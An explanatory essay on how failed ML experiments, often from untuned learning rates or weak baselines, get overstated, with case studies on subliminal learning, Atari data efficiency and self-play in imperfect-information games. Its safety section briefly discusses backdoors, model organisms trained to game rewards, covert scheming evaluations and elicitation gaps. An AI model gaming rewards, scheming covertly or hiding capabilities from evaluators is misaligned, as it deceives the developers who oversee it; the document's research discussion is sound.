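# Negative results in alignment and deep reinforcement learning that came from weak optimisation or under-tuned baselines

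## Why a failed experiment is weak evidence that something cannot be done

In machine learning, a negative result is an experiment in which a method, an attack or a training run failed to produce the effect that researchers were looking for. Such results are influential in AI safety and alignment, which aim to keep AI systems from doing harm and to make them behave as their developers intend. But several well-known negative results were wholly or partly overturned when somebody tried again with a better learning rate, more computing power, a wider search or an older method that the first team had neglected. The number of choices that go into a training run helps explain why this keeps happening.

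### Training as search

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is a search for weights that make the function do some job well. The usual procedure, gradient descent, starts from random weights, computes the error on some examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − ε∇f(θ), where f is the error, ∇f(θ) is its gradient (the direction of steepest increase), and ε is the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. Training tries only a tiny fraction of the possible settings, so it can miss good weights even when they exist.

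If a model has a single weight θ and its error is θ², the error is smallest at θ = 0. The gradient is 2θ, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate ε multiplies θ by 1 − 2ε. A learning rate of 0.1 shrinks θ by a fifth at each step and brings it practically to zero within fifty steps. A learning rate of 1.1 multiplies θ by −1.2, so θ moves further from zero each time. At 0.0001, θ covers only 18% of the distance to zero in a thousand steps. A researcher who tried only 1.1 and 0.0001 might wrongly conclude that gradient descent cannot minimise θ².

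The learning rate is one of many hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training begins. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine items to tune for AdamW alone, the standard optimiser for language models (an optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). They include the batch size, which is the number of examples behind each step, and weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. Good values differ from job to job. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the settings for a family of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can test detection or removal methods on them. For models of 7 to 20 billion weights, the learning rate was 0.0001 for training a model to game its reward, and a tenth of that for training one to misbehave broadly after narrow bad training. The 70-billion-weight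 models had lower rates than most of the smaller ones and, in most cases, more passes through the data.

A seed is the number that fixes the randomness of a training run, such as the order of the examples. Runs that differ only in their seed can produce different results, so using several seeds shows how much of a result is luck. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used five seeds for each smaller configuration but only one for each 70-billion-weight configuration, because larger models take more compute. This is normal practice, so evidence is often thinnest for the largest models.

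Researchers look for good hyperparameter values by running a sweep, a set of runs that differ only in chosen hyperparameters. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) includes a small sweep of five learning rates on a logarithmic scale between 0.0001 and 0.01. Five runs leave little room to vary weight decay as well, so the experimenters did the sweep twice, once with a high weight decay and once with a very low one. A team's tuning budget is the number of configurations it tries, or the amount of computing it uses, in such sweeps. A baseline is the simpler or older method that the team compares a new one against. Most papers on new optimisers use AdamW as a baseline.

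Supervised fine-tuning trains an existing model further on example answers that it should imitate. For example, a company that wants polite customer service collects polite replies, and gradient descent raises the probability the model assigns to each word in them. Learning tends to be quick because every word provides a training signal. When fine-tuning fails, the cause may as easily be too few examples, or too little variety in them, as a bad learning rate.

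Reinforcement learning trains a system without example answers. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Policy gradient methods do this by adjusting the probabilities of actions directly. One widely used method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits the size of each update so that one unusual batch of experience cannot ruin what the system has learned. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason at length before they answer, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning can fail because the system never happens on a rewarded action. It then gets no signal, and more steps of the same training may change nothing. People also set how widely the system explores.

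### Three readings of one failure

A failed run shows that one set of weights, one dataset and one list of settings did not work, and a training log is enough to support that observation. The claim that a method fails even when well tuned is much larger, because it concerns the best of many configurations, most of which nobody ran. Supporting it takes at least a sweep whose best value lies inside the range tested and not at its edge. The claim that nothing within a given budget succeeds is larger still, because it covers every method, prompt and dataset the budget allows, including ones nobody has thought of. Papers tend to report the observation as if it were one of the larger claims, often in the title.

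A 2026 dispute over subliminal learning shows the gap between failing to produce an effect and showing that it cannot be produced. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, by training on another model's output that has no visible connection with the trait, such as lists of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small add-on matrices, whose size is set by a number called the rank. Students picked up the trait most strongly at middling ranks, and the effect vanished when the team trained all the weights. They concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, though they also wrote that they had run only a subset of the possible experiments.

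Later runs in the same setting reproduced their curve at a single shared learning rate and then got rid of it. With a learning rate chosen for each rank, low ranks passed on the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full training still failed on those 10,000 examples at every learning rate, and succeeded when the dataset grew, towards a million examples in the case of full training. So the observations of Nief and colleagues stand, and the claim that full training cannot transmit the trait does not. What is left of it is a statement about a budget: 10,000 examples and a few passes through them were too little. (The later runs do not bear on their other main finding, that the effect weakens when the prompt at test time differs from the one in training.)

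### How far a failure should move belief

Suppose that, before the experiment, the probability that the thing is possible is 0.5. Let s be the chance that the experiment would have found it if it is possible. If the thing is impossible, the experiment is certain to fail; if it is possible, the experiment fails with probability 1 − s. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the thing is impossible, given a failure:

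P(impossible | failure) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − s))

Let s be the chance that the experiment would succeed if the thing were possible. With s = 0.3, a failure raises the probability of "impossible" from 0.5 to only 0.59. With s = 0.95, a failure raises it to 0.95. Researchers could report both failures as "we tried it and it did not work". The result also depends on the starting probability. Somebody who gave the thing a 90% chance of being possible should put "impossible" at 0.14 after a failure with s = 0.3, and at 0.69 after a failure with s = 0.95.

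Repeating the experiment helps if the repeats are independent. If each attempt has a chance s = 0.3 of finding something that exists, five independent attempts all miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or 0.17. The probability of "impossible" then rises from 0.59 after one failure to 0.86 after five. Five seeds at the same bad learning rate all fail for the same reason, so they provide little more evidence than a single run.

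The same arithmetic applies to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that n independent trials with no harmful output multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ, where q₁ is the chance that one trial produces harmful output from a dangerous model and q₀ is the same chance for an acceptable model. With q₀ at zero and a single trial, the factor is 1 − s, where s = q₁. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, and the harm rate is one in a thousand for a dangerous model and half that for an acceptable one. The factor is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. If the rates were instead one in a hundred and half that, the same result would give a factor of about 0.07, which is strong evidence.

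Medicine faced the same problem earlier. Kaur recounts that in early drug approvals, the absence of adverse events in small trials was taken as a sign of safety, and that failures such as thalidomide led to the modern demand for trials with enough statistical power. Power, the chance that a trial detects a real effect, is the same quantity as s.

No single failed run can establish that something is impossible, but one reproducible success shows that it is possible, however many earlier attempts failed, unless that success is a false positive.

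Papers rarely state s, the probability that the experiment would have succeeded if success were possible. Readers have to estimate it from what the experimenters tried. Most arguments over a reported failure are about s, such as whether the range of learning rates was wide enough, whether the runs were long enough, or whether anyone tried the obvious alternative. A positive control, a test case that researchers already know to be solvable, is one way to make the estimate less speculative.

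Around 2010, many deep learning researchers believed that simple gradient methods could hardly train deep networks from random starting weights, and that training them required Hessian-free optimisation, an elaborate second-order method (one that also uses the curvature of the error). Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013), in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, went back to gradient descent with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the previous step's velocity. They raised the momentum on a schedule, tried several ceilings for it and six learning rates, and chose the scale of the starting weights carefully. On one standard task, the error fell from 0.48 without momentum to 0.074. The original second-order result was 0.11, with a regularisation penalty that makes the comparison inexact, and an improved second-order version reached 0.058. Halving the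 scale of the starting weights raised the error to 16. On recurrent networks, which process sequences, momentum did slightly worse than Hessian-free optimisation. *Training Neural Networks with Stochastic Hessian-Free Optimization* (2013) notes that second-order methods also avoid the careful schedule tuning that momentum needs.

### Hidden successes and flattered rivals

The failures before 2013 came from weak optimisers, which can make a solvable problem look impossible because the search or training procedure is too poor, too short or too badly configured to find a solution that exists. An under-tuned baseline is a method that researchers ran with worse settings or less effort than the method they compare with it. This makes the other method look better than it is, even if nobody claims that anything is impossible.

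The clearest recent case comes from optimiser research, where many papers have announced optimisers that train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined the AdamW settings that several of these papers had copied from the published GPT-3 recipe. Tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights, a gain as large as most of those claimed for the new optimisers. They then tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, by varying one setting at a time and repeating until nothing improved. None of the others was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and on a model with 1.2 billion weights the best was only about 1.1 times as fast.

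Comparing two methods with identical settings can still be unfair. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, a rival to AdamW, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1, so a shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. *Navigating LLM Valley* recommends comparable tuning budgets instead. That is the right way to compare methods, but it does little to support a claim that something is impossible, because equal budgets can both be far too small.

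### Why safety work is exposed

Safety decisions often rest on one of two negative results: "the model cannot do X" or "training cannot remove X".

AI companies decide how strongly to safeguard a model based on which dangerous things they believe it cannot do. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from set thresholds. Anthropic replaced that text in February 2026, but regulation in California, New York and the European Union has built on such frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three new models reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI chose safeguards to match. A month later, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier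 of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in its next model, Astra. It tightened its controls because of that possibility, and by September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

Google DeepMind based a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy, on inability. It argued, citing tests on proxy tasks, that the model lacked the skills to cause severe harm while covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that a list of passed and failed tests does not settle whether the model lacks these skills, and asks how strongly the results support that claim. That depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do through prompting, tools or training, because poor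 elicitation and real inability produce the same low score. OpenAI similarly cautioned about its alignment results for Astra that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

The claim that training cannot remove something comes up most often with backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. If ordinary safety training cannot remove a backdoor, developers cannot rely on it to fix a model that somebody has tampered with. But *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that whether a given kind of training works varies with the model and the recipe.

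If a developer wrongly believes that a model cannot do something, it ships the model with too little protection, and outsiders with more time and resources for tuning may find the capability that the evaluators missed. A wrong belief that training cannot remove a backdoor, though it seems cautious, can turn researchers away from a simple remedy that works and lead them to build elaborate defences against a problem that a different learning rate would have solved.

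## Whether model-free agents can learn Atari games from little data

Atari video games, a standard test of reinforcement learning, provide one of the best-documented cases of an under-tuned baseline. In the late 2010s, the best agents needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps to learn a game that people pick up in minutes. *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) limited agents to 100,000 interactions per game. Each interaction is one choice of action, repeated for four frames, so the limit is about two hours of play. The paper's new agent, SimPLe, far outperformed Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, under this limit. SimPLe is model-based: it learns to predict how the game will respond to its actions. Rainbow is model-free: it learns which actions pay off without predicting the next screen. Researchers later found that Rainbow could learn about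 as much as SimPLe from the same amount of data after they changed a few of its settings, so the original comparison had understated what model-free agents can learn from little data.

### How the two agents learn

Rainbow is an improved version of the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that estimates how much reward will eventually follow each available action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. It keeps past experience in a replay buffer, where each entry records a screen, the agent's action, the reward and the next screen. In each update, Rainbow draws 32 entries at random and adjusts its weights so that its estimates fit them better. By default it makes one update for every four interactions, and it can reuse an entry many times.

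SimPLe trains a separate network, the world model, to predict the next screen and the reward from the last four screens and an action. It then uses PPO to practise inside the world model. Next it plays the real game for another 6,400 interactions, trains the world model further and practises again. Fifteen rounds of this, plus some random play at the start, take 102,400 real interactions and 15.2 million simulated ones. Errors in the predicted screens build up, so the simulation restarts from a recorded real screen about every 50 steps.

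On more than half of the games, Rainbow needed at least twice as many interactions to reach SimPLe's score. The gap was widest on Freeway, where Rainbow needed more than ten times as many interactions as SimPLe. In that game, the player steers a chicken across a busy road and cars keep knocking it back, so an agent that acts at random almost never gets across to earn a reward.

### A search aimed at the wrong target

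Kaiser and colleagues called their baseline "highly tuned", and they had indeed tuned it. An appendix to their paper lists a grid over five settings:

- the number of steps of real reward that go into each learning target (1 or 3)
- the number of interactions to store before the first update (500, 5,000 or 20,000)
- whether to update after every interaction or every fourth
- how often to refresh the target network, a frozen copy of the network that keeps the learning targets steady (four values)
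- whether to draw replay entries evenly or to favour those with large errors.

For each of the 96 combinations, the team trained five agents on a single game, Pong, for up to a million interactions. They kept the combination with the best average.

The grid search included at most one update per interaction, so it left out four and eight. Tuning at a million interactions probably hurt the baseline more, since the comparison with SimPLe allowed only 100,000. Rainbow scored 20.6 on Pong after a million interactions, close to the maximum of 21, but after 100,000 it scored −19.5, hardly better than the −20.4 of random play. Choosing settings by their score at a million interactions does little to favour those that learn quickly at the start. The winning combination updated after every fourth interaction and stored 20,000 interactions before its first update, which is 2% of a million but 20% of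 100,000. In the comparison with SimPLe, the baseline therefore made only about 20,000 updates per game.

### Eight updates per interaction

Kielak (2020), in *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency*, argued that SimPLe's advantage came from the amount of training it did on each piece of data. The measure is r, the number of updates per real interaction. For standard Rainbow, r is 1/4. SimPLe takes at least 800,000 simulated steps for every 6,400 real ones, which comes to

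(800,000 + 6,400) / 6,400 = 126

steps of experience per real interaction. With one update for every four steps, r would be 126/4, or 31.5. This is only an equivalent, because SimPLe learns by PPO and has no DQN inside it. It is the r of a DQN agent that practised on as much experience as SimPLe does.

Kielak then retrained Rainbow with r = 8, the value that gave the best results. The retrained agent also stopped exploring at random sooner and refreshed its target network more often. It beat the original baseline on all 26 games and split the games 13 to 13 with SimPLe. In Kielak's table, the Freeway scores are 0.1 for the tuned baseline, 16.7 for SimPLe and 25 for the retrained Rainbow. The retrained Rainbow finished in under a day on eight processor cores, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

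The retrained Rainbow did better than SimPLe by median score but worse by mean score. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%, the median over the games was 20% for Rainbow and 10% for SimPLe. The means of Kielak's per-game figures are about 29% for Rainbow and 37% for SimPLe. SimPLe's mean is higher because it did extremely well on a few games such as Boxing and Crazy Climber.

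Kielak drew the stronger conclusion that SimPLe's gains came from the extra updates and not from the world model. The experiment shows that extra updates are enough for Rainbow to match SimPLe, but it does not establish this stronger conclusion, because nobody ran SimPLe with fewer simulated steps to see whether its lead disappeared. The two agents also have different strengths. SimPLe scored about three times as much as the retrained Rainbow on Crazy Climber and less than half as much on Hero, which would be odd if the world model were only a way to make more updates. Kielak also cites Freeway as support, but it is a poor guide because scores depend so much on whether the agent gets across the road early on. SimPLe's five runs on Freeway had a mean of 16.7 and a standard deviation of 15.7. In the results table of *Simulus* (2025), two later world-model agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, score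 zero on Freeway although their averages over all the games are above human level.

A second comparison in the same paper strengthens the general point about baselines. Episodic backward update, a model-free method that learns from whole episodes in reverse order, had beaten standard DQN on 20 of 25 games. When Kielak let DQN update after every interaction, the newer method beat it on 14. Kielak notes that Holland, Talvitie and Bowling had already given DQN extra updates in a 2018 study, and that their agent with a learned model then did no better than DQN.

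### Replay as a kind of model

Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides at DeepMind had already reached a similar result with fewer updates in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019). Their version of Rainbow updated once per interaction, started after 1,600 interactions and counted 20 steps of real reward in each learning target. It also had a smaller network and a higher learning rate, though they did not tune it exhaustively. Its median score matched SimPLe's after 70,000 interactions and was roughly 25% higher after 100,000. It drew 3.2 million entries from replay, while SimPLe used 15.2 million simulated steps.

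The DeepMind researchers reported that their agent beat SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games (their table of scores gives 16), but they took SimPLe's scores from the first preprint. Kaiser and colleagues later improved most of those scores by training the world model for longer, and Kielak used the later scores. Against those, the DeepMind agent wins 13 games and loses 13. The final version of the SimPLe paper acknowledges this and calls the results "on a par".

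| | Baseline in Kaiser and colleagues | Rainbow in Kielak | Rainbow in van Hasselt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates per interaction | 1/4 | 8 | 1 |
| Interactions before the first update | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1,600 |
| Updates in 100,000 interactions (approximate) | 20,000 | 640,000 | 98,000 |
| Freeway score | 0.1 | 25 | 27.9 |
| SimPLe's Freeway score in the same comparison | 16.7 (later version) | 16.7 (later version) | 20.3 (first preprint) |

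The DeepMind team also tested which change mattered. Going back to one update every four interactions hurt performance more than shortening the run of real rewards from 20 steps to 5, and the 5-step version still did about as well as SimPLe. The number of separate updates was what helped, because quadrupling the batch size while keeping updates rare did not make up the difference, even though the agent then saw just as many replay entries.

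The original grid included both one update per interaction and an early start, so it may have contained a combination close to SimPLe's level. If so, the search missed it because settings were compared on Pong after a million interactions. Comparing them at 100,000 interactions might not have been enough, since the DeepMind agent scored −19.3 on Pong at that point and a team judging by Pong alone would have rejected it. Giving Rainbow as much tuning as SimPLe would not have helped either if the search had kept the same target.

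Later work found that this problem is general. In *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) varied 12 hyperparameters of two DQN-style agents in about 108,000 training runs. The best values at 100,000 interactions were mostly no longer the best at 10 million interactions (40 million frames). Update frequency was among the settings that most needed retuning. Good values differed even more from game to game, and the team warns against the common practice of tuning on three to five games and testing on the full set.

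Van Hasselt and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect their result. A model of a game takes a screen and an action and returns a reward and the next screen. A replay buffer does the same, without error, for every screen and action it has stored. If an agent used a perfect learned model only to take single steps from recorded situations, the agent's updates would be identical to those from replay. An imperfect model used this way should do no better, and it can do worse because the agent may learn from transitions that could never happen. The paper proves that under some conditions such learning diverges.

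The argument applies only partly to SimPLe, which starts from recorded screens but then simulates dozens of steps, trying actions that nobody took in the real game. A replay buffer does not contain the results of such actions. The even split over 26 games suggests that in 2019 the model's errors roughly cancelled out the benefit of trying them.

### What still stands

SimPLe learned many games from two hours of play, and Rainbow with its standard settings did not. Neither reply disputes those results, but they show that the failure of one badly chosen configuration did not justify a conclusion about model-free learning in general.

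The replies left open the possibility that learned models are useful. Van Hasselt and colleagues expected them to help an agent look ahead from its current situation and choose its next action. A wrong prediction does less harm in this use, because the agent then tries the action in the real game and sees the actual result. In a small maze with four rooms, their agent learned faster the further ahead it searched. They also found that an agent can learn faster from a model that predicts backwards, from a result to the situations that might have led to it, than from one that predicts forwards.

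Both model-based and model-free agents now score far higher than they did in 2019. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists mean scores over the 26 games of 33% of the human score for SimPLe and 112% for DreamerV3. Another world-model agent, *EDELINE* (2025), reached a mean of 187% and a median of 82% without looking ahead when it acts. The model-free agent BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) still scores higher than EDELINE, with a mean of 225% and a median of 92% as listed in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Papers on world models often omit BBF and agents that search ahead from their tables, so a reader who saw only those tables could again think that model-free learning performs worse. Agents that plan with a learned model, such as EfficientZero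 V2, also perform well, though they tend to need more compute.

Part of BBF's success comes from the number of updates per interaction, the setting that the 2019 grid left out. BBF does best at eight, but more updates don't help in every game. When Chen and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight updates with their own agent, its score on Bank Heist kept improving up to eight, while its score on Breakout was best at the low end.

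The number of updates per interaction still complicates comparisons. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (November 2026), Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox combined five BBF networks into one agent, which scored 0.96 against 0.84 for a single BBF. The measure is the mean of the middle half of the scores, with human level at 1. They report that they ran both agents at only two updates per interaction to save computing, which handicapped both. But BBF's published score on the same measure is 1.045, higher than either. The researchers expect more updates to improve the combined agent too, but have not tested this.

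## Whether plain self-play can learn games with hidden information

In poker and the board game Stratego, an opponent can adapt to a player's habits, and each player knows things that the other does not. Game theorists call these games of imperfect information, a term that also covers games in which both players move at once. The simplest way to train an agent for them is self-play, in which the agent plays against a copy of itself and a standard algorithm such as PPO makes the winning moves more likely. For years most researchers thought that this would fail. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) wrote in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* that deep reinforcement learning tends to get trapped in cycles in these games. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) then compared seven algorithms over 7,000 training runs in *Reevaluating Policy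 Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. Once tuned, PPO and two similar methods did as well as or better than the specialised algorithms built to avoid the cycles.

### Going round in circles

Suppose an agent learning rock-paper-scissors through self-play plays rock too often. Paper does well against a copy of this agent, so training makes paper more likely. Once paper is common, scissors does better, and then rock again. Each step improves the agent against its current opponent, but the agent may never settle on the only safe strategy, which is to play each move with probability one third. Agents like DQN, which pick the action with the highest estimated value, have a more basic problem because they make the same move every time, so anyone who knows the move can beat them.

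Exploitability measures how badly a strategy does against the worst possible opponent. For a pair of strategies π = (π₁, π₂), one for each player, it is

expl(π) = ½ [max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′)]

where J is player 1's average payoff and player 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign. The maximum runs over every strategy π₁′ that player 1 could use against π₂, and the minimum over every strategy π₂′ that player 2 could use against π₁. The result is what a worst-case opponent would earn per game, playing each side half of the time. In poker, this opponent would know how the agent plays every possible hand but would not see the hand itself.

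If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, two players who always choose rock have an exploitability of ½ [1 − (−1)] = 1, the highest possible value. If both choose rock half of the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half of the games and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25. If both choose each move a third of the time, it is 0. A pair of strategies with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

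### Algorithms built to avoid the cycles

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, the agent repeatedly learns the best response to the average of all its earlier strategies. Each new strategy changes the average less than the one before, and the exploitability of the average falls towards zero.

Double oracle keeps a list of strategies. In each round it finds the equilibrium of the game restricted to that list, then adds the best response to that equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, a list that starts with rock gains paper and then scissors. The equilibrium is then playing each move equally often, and the search ends.

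Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) works separately on each information state, which is everything a player has seen and done so far. For each action, CFR tracks the regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action in that state. It then shifts probability towards the actions with the most regret. If both players do this, their average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

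These guarantees hold for tables that list every information state. Large games need neural networks instead, which make the methods harder to use. Fictitious play and double oracle must solve a whole reinforcement learning problem in every round. The most direct neural version of CFR samples games and divides payoffs by the probability of the sampled path. A path of ten moves, each with probability one third, can therefore get a weight of 59,049, and a network learns poorly from such erratic numbers. CFR's guarantee also covers the average strategy, not the latest one. As Liu and colleagues explain, researchers therefore have to store many old networks or train another network to imitate the average, which adds its own errors.

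### The policy gradient hypothesis

In 2023, Sokota and others published magnetic mirror descent (MMD), a policy gradient method that did about as well as CFR on small games. At each step it picks the strategy π that maximises

E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(A) is the value of action A, πₜ is the current strategy, ρ is a fixed reference strategy such as choosing at random, and KL measures how far apart two strategies are. The expression rewards good actions, keeps the strategy close to the reference and limits how far it moves in one step. Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO does the same three things, though it usually uses a bonus for randomness instead of a reference strategy. However, the literature on these games had included PPO only as a baseline that other methods beat.

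They proposed the "policy gradient hypothesis" that, with appropriate tuning, methods of this kind match or beat deep reinforcement learning based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR. The hypothesis covers only model-free training in two-player zero-sum games.

To test this, the team had to compute exploitability in games large enough to require neural networks. Most earlier papers had computed it only for tiny games such as Leduc Hold'em, a simplified poker with 936 information states. The team wrote software that computes exploitability in under two minutes for games with 6 million to 27 million information states. Later work, including *NashPG* (2025), has used it.

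The five test games were Liar's Dice, in which players bluff about dice that only they can see, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges of a board. Both boards have nine cells, and the players cannot see each other's pieces on them. In one version of each board game, a player who tries an occupied cell must choose another, while in the "abrupt" version that player loses the turn.

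For every pairing of game and algorithm, the team drew 50 configurations at random and trained each with three seeds for 10 million steps. They then took the five best configurations and trained them again with ten new seeds:

5 games × 7 algorithms × 50 configurations × 3 seeds = 5,250 runs

5 games × 7 algorithms × 5 configurations × 10 seeds = 1,750 runs

Together, these 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 processor-hours. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 scores is partly luck. If all 50 configurations had the same true mean, and single runs varied around it with a standard deviation of σ, the best three-seed average would still be about 1.3σ better than that mean. Runs with new seeds avoid this bias because nobody picked them for their scores.

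| Algorithm | Approach | Exploitability compared with the other algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | general policy gradient | lowest overall, and about level with one another |
| R-NaD | policy gradient with a specialised form of regularisation | usually higher, close or equal in a few cases |
| NFSP | fictitious play | usually higher, close or equal in a few cases |
| PSRO | double oracle | mostly far higher, with some equilibria in ordinary Dark Hex |
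| ESCHER | CFR | far higher in every game |

Matches between the trained agents gave a similar ranking. PSRO's successes in Dark Hex, the hidden-information version of Hex, are weak evidence about cycling. The first player has a fixed plan that always wins, so an equilibrium needs no randomness, which makes Dark Hex a weaker test than the other four games.

The policy gradient agents were still some way from perfect play. After 10 million steps, the team's version of MMD had an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in ordinary phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt Dark Hex. A modern form of CFR that stores the whole strategy in a table reached 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games. CFR remains much better when the table fits in memory.

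### How much randomness to reward

The entropy of a strategy measures how random it is. If p is the probability of each available move, the entropy is −Σ p ln p, which is 0 for a player who always chooses rock and about 1.1 for one who chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Policy gradient methods often add the entropy, multiplied by a coefficient α, to the reward. In a task with one player, some action is usually best, so randomness is useful mainly for exploration and a small α is enough. The defaults for PPO in seven popular software libraries lie between 0 and 0.01. Over all the runs of the three policy gradient methods, Rudolph and colleagues found the lowest average exploitability with α between 0.05 and 0.2.

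A calculation for rock-paper-scissors suggests why a small coefficient can fail completely. Suppose that each training step adds η × (average payoff − α ln p) to the logarithm of each move's probability p, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Close to the equal mix, one step multiplies the distance from it by

√((1 − ηα)² + η²/3)

With a step size η of 0.1 and no entropy bonus, a small deviation grows about fivefold in a thousand steps, so the agent spirals outwards. With a bonus of α = 0.01, the deviation still nearly doubles, but with α = 0.05 it shrinks to 4% of its original size. The threshold depends on the step size and does not carry over to neural networks, but the example shows that a sweep can miss the change from failure to success by stopping slightly too low. A researcher who tried values from a quarter to four times the usual 0.01 would have stopped at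 0.04. The Atari team had missed a good value of its update setting in the same way.

A larger bonus also pulls the agent towards an equal mix of actions, which is not the equilibrium of most games. The theorem of Liu and colleagues has the same limitation. They gave the first proof that a policy gradient method can converge in self-play in these games, but it converges to the equilibrium of a modified game that includes a regularisation term. The proof guarantees that some strategy during training, not necessarily the last, comes close to that equilibrium. It applies to an algorithm they designed for the purpose, not to PPO with a neural network.

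### Why the baseline stayed weak

Rudolph and colleagues suggest several reasons why earlier researchers did not find the better settings. Some apply generally. Tuning takes a lot of compute, and a strong baseline makes a new method look less impressive. Expectations may have made this worse. Researchers who believe PPO cannot learn these games will take a bad score as confirmation, but they will look for a mistake if their own method scores badly.

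When exploitability was too hard to compute, researchers usually scored agents by playing them against each other, which made the problem harder to notice. In games like these, agent A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, so which of two configurations scores better depends on their opponents. Researchers had no agreed set of opponents. In MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026), Sokota, one of the team, partly blamed the field for not doing the engineering needed to evaluate its algorithms rigorously.

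The sweep shows directly that the entropy coefficient matters and that the usual values are too low. The only support for the confirmation bias explanation is a plausible argument, since nobody has recorded how much effort earlier teams put into PPO or when they gave up.

### The rivals' failure is a negative result too

The study's finding that PPO does well is safer than its finding that NFSP, PSRO, ESCHER and R-NaD do poorly. PPO reached low exploitability relative to the other methods on games where many people thought it would do badly, and anyone can repeat this with the published code. The other algorithms' poor scores show only what 50 configurations and 10 million steps achieved. The researchers who chose those configurations acknowledge that they expected these algorithms to lose, and they ask readers to scrutinise their tuning.

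The tuning may have favoured PPO, PPG and MMD over the rival methods. Each sweep multiplied most default values by a random power of two, from an eighth to eight. For PPO, PPG and MMD, the team centred the entropy coefficient on 0.05, which Sokota's earlier work had found to be effective for MMD, so the sweep ran from about 0.006 to 0.4 and covered the whole range of good values. The sweeps for the rival methods mostly started from the defaults in their source code. For NFSP, these came from an example written for Leduc Hold'em, a game thousands of times smaller than those tested. The concern is weaker for ESCHER, because many of its defaults came from its developers' settings for phantom tic-tac-toe and a larger version of Dark Hex.

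Fifty configurations also cover the thirteen settings the team varied for NFSP more thinly than the eight it varied for PPO. This cannot fully explain the difference in results, because PPG had fifteen settings and still did as well as PPO. The team also tried training each new PSRO strategy for twenty times as long, but the results got worse. In abrupt Dark Hex, the exploitability of the best tenth of configurations rose from 0.75 or lower to 0.93. Longer training for each strategy leaves time for fewer strategies within 10 million steps, so this attempt does not rule out that PSRO would do well with a much larger total.

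Four of the five games are closely related, and the study tested only one algorithm from each specialised family, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. Preliminary experiments also suggested that all seven algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. The team therefore does not claim to have established the hypothesis, but its results do undermine the older claim that general policy gradient methods are unsuitable for these games.

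Even the improved baselines could be improved further. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) tuned PPO and its relatives on three of the five games and got better results than Rudolph's team. Some of the gain may come from longer training, since each run used about four million games, or at least 20 million moves in tic-tac-toe and Hex. They then changed how PPO judges its moves, which reduced exploitability by a further 15% or more.

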